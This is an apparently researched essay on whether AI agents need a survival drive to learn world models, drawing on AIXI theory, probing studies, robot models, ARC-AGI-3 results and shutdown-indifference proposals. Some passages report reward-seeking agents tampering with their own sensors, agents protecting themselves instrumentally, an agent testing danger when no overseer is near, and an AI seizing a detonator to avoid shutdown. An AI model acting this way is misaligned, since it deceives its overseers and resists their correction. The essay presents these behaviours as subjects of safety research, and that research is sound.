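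Smaller shifts in reward change how much risk an agent accepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a one-half chance that the agent ceases to exist before receiving the reward. The first step's reward counts at half its value, and this weight halves at each later step. Always choosing the safe action is then worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth $2/3$. If an engineer subtracted 0.6 from both rewards, the safe action would be worth 0.4 and the risky one $1.4/3$, about 0.47. The agent would still avoid certain death, but it would now choose the risky action at every step.

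Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might exploit this by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it destroys itself once it is competent enough. They concede that a suicidal agent would pose its own dangers.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability means death. They think it could equally well represent ignorance, since a hypothesis may just have stopped making predictions. An agent could respond to this ignorance by assuming the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open. Adding a constant to all rewards would then not change the agent's behavior, because the worst case would shift too. So the suicidal agent appears only if death's value stays fixed at 0 while other rewards shift.

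### Why survivors come to feel safe

Suppose a robot gives equal probability to two hypotheses about a staircase. Either each step has a 2 per cent chance of destroying the robot, or there is no risk. Every safe step multiplies the odds that the staircase is dangerous by 0.98. After 50 safe steps, the robot gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 27 per cent, and after 200 steps about 1.7 per cent. But if the staircase is dangerous, the next step is as likely to destroy the robot as the first one was.

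Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any risky environment, they define a safe twin, identical except that the agent can't die in it. Each time the agent survives a risk, it gives the safe twin more weight relative to the true environment. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the true environment, and a dead agent can't update its beliefs. If AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero, whatever the real risk.

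This reasoning is sound. If 1,000 robots start on safe staircases and 1,000 on dangerous ones, all of the first group and about 18 of the second will still be running after 200 steps. About 1.7 per cent of the survivors are therefore in danger, which is exactly the probability each survivor assigns to being in danger. But the 18 on dangerous staircases can never discover their error.

Watching other robots fall doesn't entirely solve the problem. The same things happen to other robots in the true environment and its safe twin, so seeing one fall doesn't change the agent's relative odds for the two. The agent can learn which staircases destroy robots, but to apply that lesson to itself, it must already give enough weight to the hypothesis that it will break as they did. That weight could come from its preference for simplicity, if a rule covering all robots takes a shorter program than a rule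 with an exception for the agent.

A learner gets no training data from its own death, but a training procedure that resets the simulator can still use that death, and so can natural selection.

An agent that avoids danger doesn't similarly conclude that it can't die. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that it would survive a jump. It becomes sure that it will go on living, but it still assigns some probability to a jump killing it.

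*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that AIXI learns to correctly predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of actions it never takes. This is a serious gap in a world model meant for planning.

### Four objectives, and a way to cheat

If an objective affects learning through the agent's actions, some objectives should lead to better world models than others. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compare four agents modelled on AIXI that differ in what gives them utility and how far ahead they look. Each agent has a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them. The box represents any shortcut a real machine might take by tampering with its sensors.

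| Agent | What earns it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal, preferably soon | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses as possible | Mostly leaves it alone |

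The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If its average reward without the box is $\bar r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, and possibly sooner. For an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds.

The prediction-seeking agent behaves this way because it can choose its inputs, and the easiest way to predict them all is to make them dull. This may seem surprising, since a world model is also meant to predict accurately, but a network that engineers train on fixed data can't choose its inputs. The box is nearly useless to the knowledge-seeking agent, because an agent learns little from observations it wrote itself.

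Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal by putting each agent's code inside the environment, which can rewrite it. They count an agent as dead when changes to its code stop it from pursuing its objective. They also define a survival agent, whose only objective is to keep its code intact. It earns 1 for each step in which its code is intact and 0 otherwise.

Once the reward-seeking agent has fixed its signal at 1, it can lose reward only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau work through a simplified case in which any change turns the agent into a simpleton that always receives 0. In that case, the reward-seeking agent and the survival agent have the same best policy. The argument assumes that both agents already know their environment, and the paper doesn't present it as a general proof. The reward-seeking agent still protects itself only for the sake of its reward, so its self-preservation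 is instrumental.

The prediction-seeking agent also needs its code intact to keep scoring, but the box replaces everything it observes, including any sign of danger. To protect itself, it has to look at the real world, where it will make prediction mistakes. The goal-seeking agent faces a similar conflict. It might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The reward-seeking agent can avoid the conflict by falsifying only its reward and leaving its other observations unchanged.

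The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, because it can't learn once its code is gone. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it more timid, but it still investigates the real world as its designers intended. It has to find things it didn't expect as well as stay intact.

This comparison weakens the mortality argument. The agent whose objective requires it to learn about the world values its survival only as a means to that objective. The survival agent, which has the most at stake, stops exploring in some environments. In Ring and Orseau's example, one of two actions deletes the agent's code for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this pattern, it never tries that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful. However, the survival agent does gain from exploring where it can do so safely,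 and reward-seeking agents can also stop exploring too early.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argues that an agent can avoid deluding itself without seeking knowledge for its own sake if it calculates utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of them. A delivery robot of this kind would value the parcel's arrival as represented in its world model, so it would gain nothing from a signal it knew to be fake. Hibbard supports the proposal with examples, not a general proof, and designers would have to specify in advance what the robot should look for in a model it hasn't learned yet.

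Seeking knowledge can also be fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that explore enough to eventually become optimal in any environment a program could generate. Several known examples explore as a knowledge-seeking agent would, including Inq, the subject of *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). The more Inq expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to explore.

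Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any given event, including its own destruction, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. The proof assumes that no course of action leads to nearly perfect rewards for ever, because that would give the agent a reason to stop exploring. In the real world, an agent that could no longer reach anything dangerous would have lost most of its abilities, so the paper calls it incapacitated. "Optimal" refers to the best that an agent can do from its present position, so a robot at the bottom of a lift shaft is optimal if nothing it could do would help.

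The proposed remedy is Mentee, an agent that lets a mentor explore for it. Mentee hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn a lot, and less often as it learns. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor. Mentee therefore learns about danger from someone who already knows how to avoid it, and doesn't need a stronger wish to survive.

### The anvil problem

Fox's *Anvil Problem* quotes a 2008 comment in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts that AIXI will one day drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI can't represent the fact that its thinking takes place in a machine that the anvil could crush, which is a deeper problem than ordinary ignorance of danger.

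Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think of himself as part of the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents dualistic, because they exchange actions and observations with the world from outside it. This follows from AIXI's mathematics, because its hypotheses cover only what programs can generate, and no program can carry out AIXI's own calculation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's hypotheses therefore also leave out the true environment if it contains a second AIXI.

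This need not conflict with the idea that AIXI can estimate its chance of dying, since predicting that percepts will stop is different from predicting that they will stop because a particular computer has broken. In the discussion below his essay *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) says that a program that halts is closer to a prediction that everything, including AIXI, will end than to a picture of the world without AIXI.

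In the essay itself, he argues that AIXI would have little reason even to expect the halt. A program that fits all of AIXI's past percepts and then stops when the anvil lands is longer than some program that fits them equally well and carries on. AIXI has never experienced a halt, so it has no evidence to make up for the extra length.

### A survival drive or a self-model?

One remedy is to give the agent something like fear. In Bensinger's dialogue, the character who defends AIXI proposes that engineers reduce its reward whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so after losing reward for eight dangers, it should recognise the ninth. It could then behave sensibly without understanding death.

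Bensinger replies that the agent would learn what its programmers consider dangerous, so it would be unprepared for any hazard they hadn't thought of. It might also jump off a cliff to find out whether there is a huge reward at the bottom, since small punishments near the edge don't rule that out. To be sure of not jumping, the agent would have to expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could ever earn. It might also notice that punishments come only when someone is near the button, and then test the cliff when nobody is there.

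Bensinger would instead have each hypothesis describe a whole world that contains the agent's hardware, along with a "bridge" that links the agent's percepts to events in that hardware. Christov-Moore and colleagues similarly require an agent's model to include its own body. A robot with such a model could see an anvil crush another robot of the same make and infer that an anvil would crush it too. The model gives it a reason to apply the same rule to itself, a reason that the robot watching others fall on the staircase might lack.

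Nobody has a complete theory of such an agent. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, a version whose hypotheses can include agents like itself, but it still needs unlimited computing power. They also analyse joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as part of the data to explain. They prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment that repeats its last action, though only if an adversary picks the actions. A standard adjustment to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment.

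AIXI might also learn enough about its hardware from harmless damage. The defender in Bensinger's dialogue suggests holding a magnet to a fuse so that AIXI sees its arm slow down. A reader of the essay proposes running AIXI on several machines that share data, so that losing one shows it what destruction does. Bensinger doubts this would be enough, because AIXI might learn that damage to its machines weakens its influence there and still expect to keep acting in some other way once they were all gone.

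Human experience offers some evidence for both remedies. Another reader told Bensinger that his own children would have been maimed or killed long ago if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger agreed that representing oneself as part of the world may be necessary for avoiding such accidents, but isn't sufficient. People born unable to feel pain know that they have bodies, but they still injure themselves badly and often. Pain clearly helps keep people safe, though it is a warning signal and doesn't require any thought of death.

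A self-model lets the agent predict that the anvil would end its percepts, but whether it avoids the anvil depends on its objective, as with the robots that earned +0.1 and −0.1 per step. Instrumental self-preservation can be enough to make it avoid the anvil.

A survival drive can't replace a self-model, just as it couldn't save a robot that failed to foresee a stair collapsing. Ring and Orseau's survival agent can tell which events would end it because their design lets it see its own code at every step. Without that information, it couldn't tell that a falling anvil would destroy it, so it would have no reason to avoid one.

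## Have systems with no built-in survival drive learned useful world models?

AIXI is purely theoretical, but engineers have trained many real systems without a built-in survival drive. If even one of these has learned a useful world model, a survival drive is not necessary for learning one. The source of the knowledge also matters, because a system could have got it from creatures that do have a survival drive.

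Correct answers don't show that a network contains a world model, since they can come from memorised rules. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Researchers must recover some property of the world from the network's internal activity and show that the network's predictions depend on it. They usually start by training a probe, a small program that learns to read a property, such as the position of a game piece, from the activity. They then change the activity to represent the piece in a different position and check whether the predictions change to match.

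### Language models

A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Its error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a story says that a robot stepped on a rotten stair, and the next word is "fell". The model's error is about 2.3 if it gave "fell" a probability of 0.1, but only about 0.22 if it gave it 0.8. As Zhu points out, text is full of actions and their consequences. Depending on what comes before the next word, the same training can teach a model what an action leads to, which action someone will take, or which action must have produced a certain result.

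This error does not depend on whether the model continues to exist. Training also differs from natural selection because it gradually corrects one network instead of removing the networks that fail. Companies usually train their models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, and some of the finished systems show signs of self-preservation. The clearest evidence therefore comes from models trained only on prediction.

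The best-known early evidence came from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that later probes could read the whole board from the network's activity with over 99 per cent accuracy. When researchers altered the activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match, even if no real game could have produced that board. The network had learned where the discs were because this helped it to predict the next move.

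More recently, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested whether people and language models could read short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and say where one of the objects ended up. People were right 75 per cent of the time when answering in their own words and 79 per cent of the time when choosing between answers. A language model with 410 million parameters, very small by current standards, did about as well. Two models with around 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes, even on stories with four objects and four locations, which were harder than any the people read.

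The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer. But the models also succeeded when the objects had made-up names, so they weren't just relying on where such things usually belong. Further training to follow instructions helped the models answer direct questions, but it did not make them better at giving the right location a higher probability than a wrong one, an ability they had apparently already learned from prediction.

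A model can answer such questions without tracking everything as it reads. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes to look for a running record of what was in each of several boxes, but found none. Instead, the models gathered the relevant facts about a box once a question mentioned it. That is enough for answering questions, but a robot planning a route may depend on things nobody has asked about.

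Some engineers use language models for planning. *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, a system in which a language model predicts in words what each possible click on a web page would do before the system chooses one. Predicting first works better than reacting to the page alone, but errors add up as the model predicts further ahead.

### Good predictions without a coherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program can make accurate predictions without having a world model. Its example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it contains no information about the board.

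They then trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. The researchers tested whether each network allowed the same continuations after two routes that ended in the same place, and different ones after routes that ended in different places. They also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn it had rated least likely.

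| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Score for treating the same place alike | 10% | 50% |
| Score for telling different places apart | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | 6% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 51% |

The network trained on shortest routes was excellent at finding them, but it failed when a few detours were added. The network trained on random walks handled detours much better, probably because its data covered far more of the situations possible on a street map. Still, the map that the researchers drew from its routes contained impossible streets and flyovers that do not exist.

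Contrary to the earlier conclusion, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk network did contain an accurate map. Probes of its internal activity identified 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When the researchers altered this activity to represent the taxi as next to its destination, the network predicted the turn that would finish the journey. This worked at least once for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test. They also found that the network represented the direction of the destination. Without this representation, it still chose legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

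The network made these mistakes because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. On a long ride that is still far from its destination, the pattern for the true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. Strengthening the correct pattern or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

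Beckmann and colleagues also re-examined the test in which two routes end at the same place. In all 146 pairs they checked, including the 94 that failed the test, the network represented both routes as ending at the correct intersection. The failures came later, when the continuations led the network into unfamiliar situations.

This is good evidence that prediction alone can produce an accurate map, but the network still isn't reliable. In one of the harder tests, it left the real streets on 8.5 per cent of rides. A delivery robot that loses track of which stair it is on can step on a broken one, just as it could if its map were wrong. The detailed analysis also covers only the random-walk network, so its conclusions may not apply to the network trained on shortest routes.

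### From orbits to forces

A network can also predict well without learning the causes of what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for a formula that fit its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law.

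They found something similar in networks trained on Othello. When they asked such a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the discs wrong, but the board it produced allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the distinctions that its training tested. Natural selection can have the same effect, as with the animal that saw salt in two colours, which showed how good a patch was to eat but not how much salt there was. A learner tends to leave out whatever its score doesn't depend on, whether that score comes from prediction or survival.

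Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the problem with the planets to the network's design. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate codes, with no indication that neighbouring codes stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not grow. The remaining difference depended on how much of the past the network received as input.

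With 100 past positions, the network learned the geometry of ellipses, as Kepler did, and continued the curve. With only two, it learned to represent forces. Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. Over a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position and $\vec a_t$ its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line, so a network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict the bend.

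So the network learned about forces when the researchers restricted its input, and it did not need a survival drive to do so. The result also shows a limit of training on prediction alone. The network that learned ellipses made better long-range predictions, so training that rewarded only accuracy would have favoured it. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that represents forces would perform better in truly unfamiliar situations, but they have not tested this.

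*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason why language models may learn untidy world models. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each prediction can draw directly on any earlier token, so training does little to make the network compress the past into a summary of the current situation. To address this, Teoh and colleagues add a second prediction target, the network's own next internal state, which it must predict from its current state and the next token. They prove that if a network meets both targets perfectly, its current state must contain everything from the past that helps predict the future. They also report better planning and reasoning in practice.

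### Video and robot models

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned mostly from videos with parts hidden. The network had to predict a summary of each hidden part rather than every pixel. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the model has 1.2 billion parameters and trained on over a million hours of internet video. Engineers then used just 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it the effects of actions. They did not label which recordings showed success, and they gave the model no reward.

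The finished system can control a robot arm in a laboratory that supplied none of its training data. A person shows it a picture of the desired result. The system then uses its model to predict the outcomes of many sequences of actions, and scores each sequence by how close its predicted outcome is to the picture (*Physically Viable World Models*, 2026). The robot carries out the beginning of the best sequence, and the system plans again. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent for picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down in new surroundings.

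This is a world model in the strict sense, because it predicts the results of actions the robot has not taken, and the robot relies on those predictions. If such a system controlled the delivery robot and its goal picture showed the robot at the office door, a predicted fall would score badly because it would leave the robot far from the door. The system would avoid the stairs without giving any weight to the robot's survival.

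Planning with V-JEPA 2 is still slow and limited. *From Generation to Simulation* reports about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a system that has to generate full images. A newer system, *RoboJEPA* (2026), keeps V-JEPA's trained video network unchanged and replaces the small set of robot recordings with a large mixture of demonstrations from different robots. Its designers study how the predictions improve with more data and larger networks, but warn that the different training data rule out a direct comparison with V-JEPA 2.

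### Learners that practise in their own world model

Dreamer, a series of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns from reward as well as prediction. Each agent acts in a game or simulator and records what happens. It uses the recordings to learn a world model that predicts the next internal state, the reward, and whether the episode will continue. It then uses this model to simulate thousands of courses of action and adjusts its policy towards those with higher predicted reward.

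The third version of Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. In Minecraft, a video game with a huge landscape and no fixed route, it learned to find diamonds without any human examples. Getting a diamond takes a long chain of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues found that the agent's success relied mainly on learning to reconstruct what it had observed, and much less on the training signal from predicting reward. So even though the agent was built to pursue reward, it learned about the world mostly through prediction.

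Dreamer 4 (2025) learned from recorded human play and practised only inside its own world model. In Minecraft itself, it found diamonds in just under 1 per cent of attempts but reached many of the earlier steps far more often.

The end of an episode enters this training as a number. For each recorded step, the program notes a 1 if the episode went on and a 0 if it ended, for example because the character died. (Reaching a time limit does not count as an ending.) The model learns to predict this number just as it predicts everything else. In simplified form, the agent then estimates the value of a course of action as

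$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t R_{t+1}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ is the predicted chance that the episode continues, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. If $c_t$ is 0, rewards after that point don't count.

Suppose the delivery robot has a 90 per cent chance of continuing if it takes the stairs, and expects future deliveries worth 3 points if it does continue. Ignoring $\gamma$ and any immediate reward, taking the stairs is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. A safe but slow corridor that leaves time for deliveries worth 2.8 is the better choice.

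As with AIXI, negative rewards can make an agent seek an ending rather than avoid it. An agent that loses a point for each step in a maze learns to reach the exit quickly, because that ends the episode. The agent predicts when its rewards will stop, and when those rewards are positive, this prediction is enough to support instrumental self-preservation without a fear of death.

The Minecraft agent did have one small incentive to look after itself. Besides one point for each new step towards the diamond, it gained 0.01 for each heart of health it recovered and lost 0.01 for each heart it lost. Hafner and colleagues did not investigate whether this health reward helped. The reward can't explain Dreamer's success in general, since many of its other tasks have no health to protect, but Minecraft is not a perfect example of learning without a survival incentive.

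Dreamer also depends heavily on being able to restart after an episode ends. Its model learns what ends an episode from past episodes, which in Minecraft include many where the agent died.

### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games

A defender of the mortality argument could reply that all these systems had plenty of practice in the kind of world they were tested on. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test systems without such practice. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. A system has to explore, work out the goal, build a model of how the game behaves and plan its moves. Untrained people can solve all the games.

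When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder reported that, in one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game using software written for that game, but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. By September, OpenAI's new model had scored far higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it on games that are not public, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

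The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

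OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better with these features. Models can be compared fairly only on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a popular comparison, which TNW had itself printed, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's score on that harness, 62.7 per cent.

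The gap between the harnesses suggests that Astra's main difficulty was retaining what it had worked out, much as the taxi network had a good map but lost track of its location. Better memory removed most of the difficulty without anyone having to give the model a reason to fear losing.

Astra's notes show part of how it represented the games. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records where the player was, that it was carrying nothing, and which way it faced. Other notes listed the rules of a game and planned several moves ahead. In a separate setup where it could write programs, Astra built models of moving guards and patrols, and wrote a tool that compared its predictions with what happened. Some outside developers build this kind of checking into their systems. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, one entry requires every proposed rule to reproduce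 the recorded history of a game before the system can make another move.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. People have a fear of death, along with everything else evolution gave them, and still needed more experience of each game. But Astra had already learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so this doesn't show how the two would compare if they started with the same knowledge. It also doesn't show whether Astra would have learned faster with a survival drive.

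The games are simpler than the real world in ways that matter to the mortality argument. Their rules are fixed, chance plays no part, and a player that loses can start again. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### Modelling the world without goals

All the agents described so far have goals, even if survival is not one of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it.

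The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and a second network answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones. The weight of a theory $T$ after data $D$ follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(T\mid D) \propto P(D\mid T)\,P(T).$$

$P(D\mid T)$ measures how well the theory predicted the data. $P(T)$ is the theory's weight before the data are considered, and it is higher for simpler theories, as in AIXI. Neither term depends on what happens to the system or on what anyone wants.

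Suppose the Scientist AI receives a repair log that covers 1,000 steps on a type of staircase and records 20 falls. Under one theory, the risk of a fall is 2 per cent per step, and under another it is 1 per cent. The log is about 50 times as probable under the 2 per cent theory, so if the system gave both theories equal weight at first, it would now strongly favour that one. It would have learned about a fatal danger without having a body that could fall or wanting to deliver a parcel.

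The design also treats a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a fact or something to imitate. A diary entry about the fear of dying would then be evidence about its writer, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue such a diary in the writer's voice.

A drawback of a system without goals is that someone else must decide which data to collect. Bengio and colleagues suggest that their system could help scientists choose informative experiments, which people would carry out. They also acknowledge that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action.

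The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to pursue it. The paper contains no results from a trained Scientist AI, so it can't show that such a system would learn a world model as good as those of agents that act. The experiments on Othello, taxi routes and planets provide better evidence, because those networks learned from fixed data and had no goals in the world they were modelling.

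### Is the knowledge borrowed from living beings?

Enactivists can accept all of these results and still deny that the machines acquired their knowledge independently. They can argue that people learned about the world because they had to live in it, and left traces of what they learned in their writing, films and games. The machines then learned the structure of those traces. Enactivists often add that nothing in the resulting models means anything to the machines.

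The point about borrowing is strongest for language models. A language model can predict that a certain mushroom will kill whoever eats it because people saw others die and wrote about it. But most people who know the mushroom is deadly also learned it from others. If this knowledge can pass from one person to another, it can also pass to a learner that is in no danger. Even if the knowledge originated with people who had a survival drive, that doesn't mean a machine needs one to learn it.

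Video also weakens the claim about origins. People choose what to film, but how a cup falls off a table doesn't depend on their struggle to survive. In the orbit experiments, a simulator computed the planets' motion from equations. DreamerV3 learned about Minecraft from the results of its own actions, without recordings of human players, although people had designed the game.

Data from living beings can even be the poorer source. Vafa and colleagues compared a network trained on Othello championship games with one trained on artificially generated games. The network trained on championship games often failed to recognise that two openings led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. The other network passed both tests almost perfectly. Expert players avoid most of the bad positions, so their games show less of what the rules allow.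 (The artificial games were also far more numerous, which may account for some of the difference.)

A defender of the mortality argument could still object that people built the simulators, chose the data and wrote the training programs. But people design every machine, so if human involvement were enough to disqualify a machine's knowledge, no experiment with a machine could count against the argument.

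Other parts of the reply concern meaning or consciousness. If things matter only to a system that can cease to exist, as enactive writers hold, a street map means nothing to the taxi network, however accurate it is. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive, particularly on how living things regulate their own bodies. But he also argues that intelligence and consciousness can each exist without the other, and that people too readily assume that one brings the other. If he is right, a machine could have an excellent world model without being conscious.

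Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, contrasts animals with "passive AI models such as LLMs" and argues that an agent could not succeed in a complex, dangerous world without internal drives, of which self-preservation is the most basic. He also lists curiosity, a wish to learn and a need to achieve goals, but gives no reason to think that these drives would fail without self-preservation. He defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf, so a machine that served only other people's goals would not qualify, however much it knew.

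In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that organisms can discover new affordances, or opportunities for action in their surroundings, because they have goals of their own. In their view, an algorithm can only work within the possibilities its designers defined. For example, nobody could list every use of a screwdriver in advance, but a person who needs to open a tin of paint may see that a screwdriver would work.

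If Roli and colleagues are right, a machine's world model would fail in the open-ended situations that matter most to the case for mortality. Astra's success with unfamiliar games counts somewhat against them, since it had to discover what its actions could do and what the goal was. But each game had a fixed set of actions and a goal that someone had chosen, so ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a machine can use things in ways nobody anticipated. Roli and colleagues also have not shown that a survival drive would enable a machine to do this. A programmer would have to define that drive too, and the machine would still be an algorithm by Roli and colleagues' own account.

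## Does making an agent indifferent to shutdown make it learn less?

The systems described so far had no survival drive because nobody gave them one. Even without such a drive, a robot built to deliver parcels has an instrumental reason to keep people away from its off-switch, because it can't deliver anything once it is off. Some safety researchers want to remove that reason too. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* describes the aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

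Making an agent indifferent to shutdown could affect its learning in two ways. The agent may lose its reason to find out certain facts, and it may then act differently and so collect different data. Neither effect arises if engineers train its world model on fixed recordings, because the error in a prediction doesn't depend on what the agent cares about.

### Compensating an agent for being switched off

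Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives its makers don't fully understand, and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. The AI has a reason to take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposes changing its utility function so that it loses no utility if the explosives go off.

Let $X$ be the event that shuts the agent down. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that point, and call them $E_1$ if $X$ then happens and $E_0$ if it doesn't. $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ are the average utilities of the two groups. Worlds without a shutdown keep their original utility $u$. In worlds with a shutdown, the new utility is

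$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

The compensating term subtracts the utility the agent would expect after a shutdown and adds the utility it would have expected without one. The agent's expected utility is then the same in both cases, and Armstrong proves that its decisions before a shutdown don't depend on how probable the shutdown is.

Suppose the delivery robot can take a short job worth 1, which it would finish by noon, or a long job worth 1.5, which it would finish after noon. Someone has a 40 per cent chance of switching it off for good at noon. An ordinary robot averages 1 from the short job and $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$ from the long one, so it takes the short job. If it knew beforehand whether it would be switched off, it would average $0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.3$, so this knowledge is worth 0.3. With Armstrong's term, the long job counts as 1.5 even if the robot is switched off.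 The compensated robot therefore takes the long job whatever the odds and has no use for the knowledge.

Nate Soares and colleagues examined this kind of design in 2015. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that the agent acts as if shutdown were impossible and has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. The delivery robot would have no reason to check whether the wire to its button had come loose. Even if it cared about keeping the stairs clear, it would have no reason to consider whether a shutdown might leave it blocking them.

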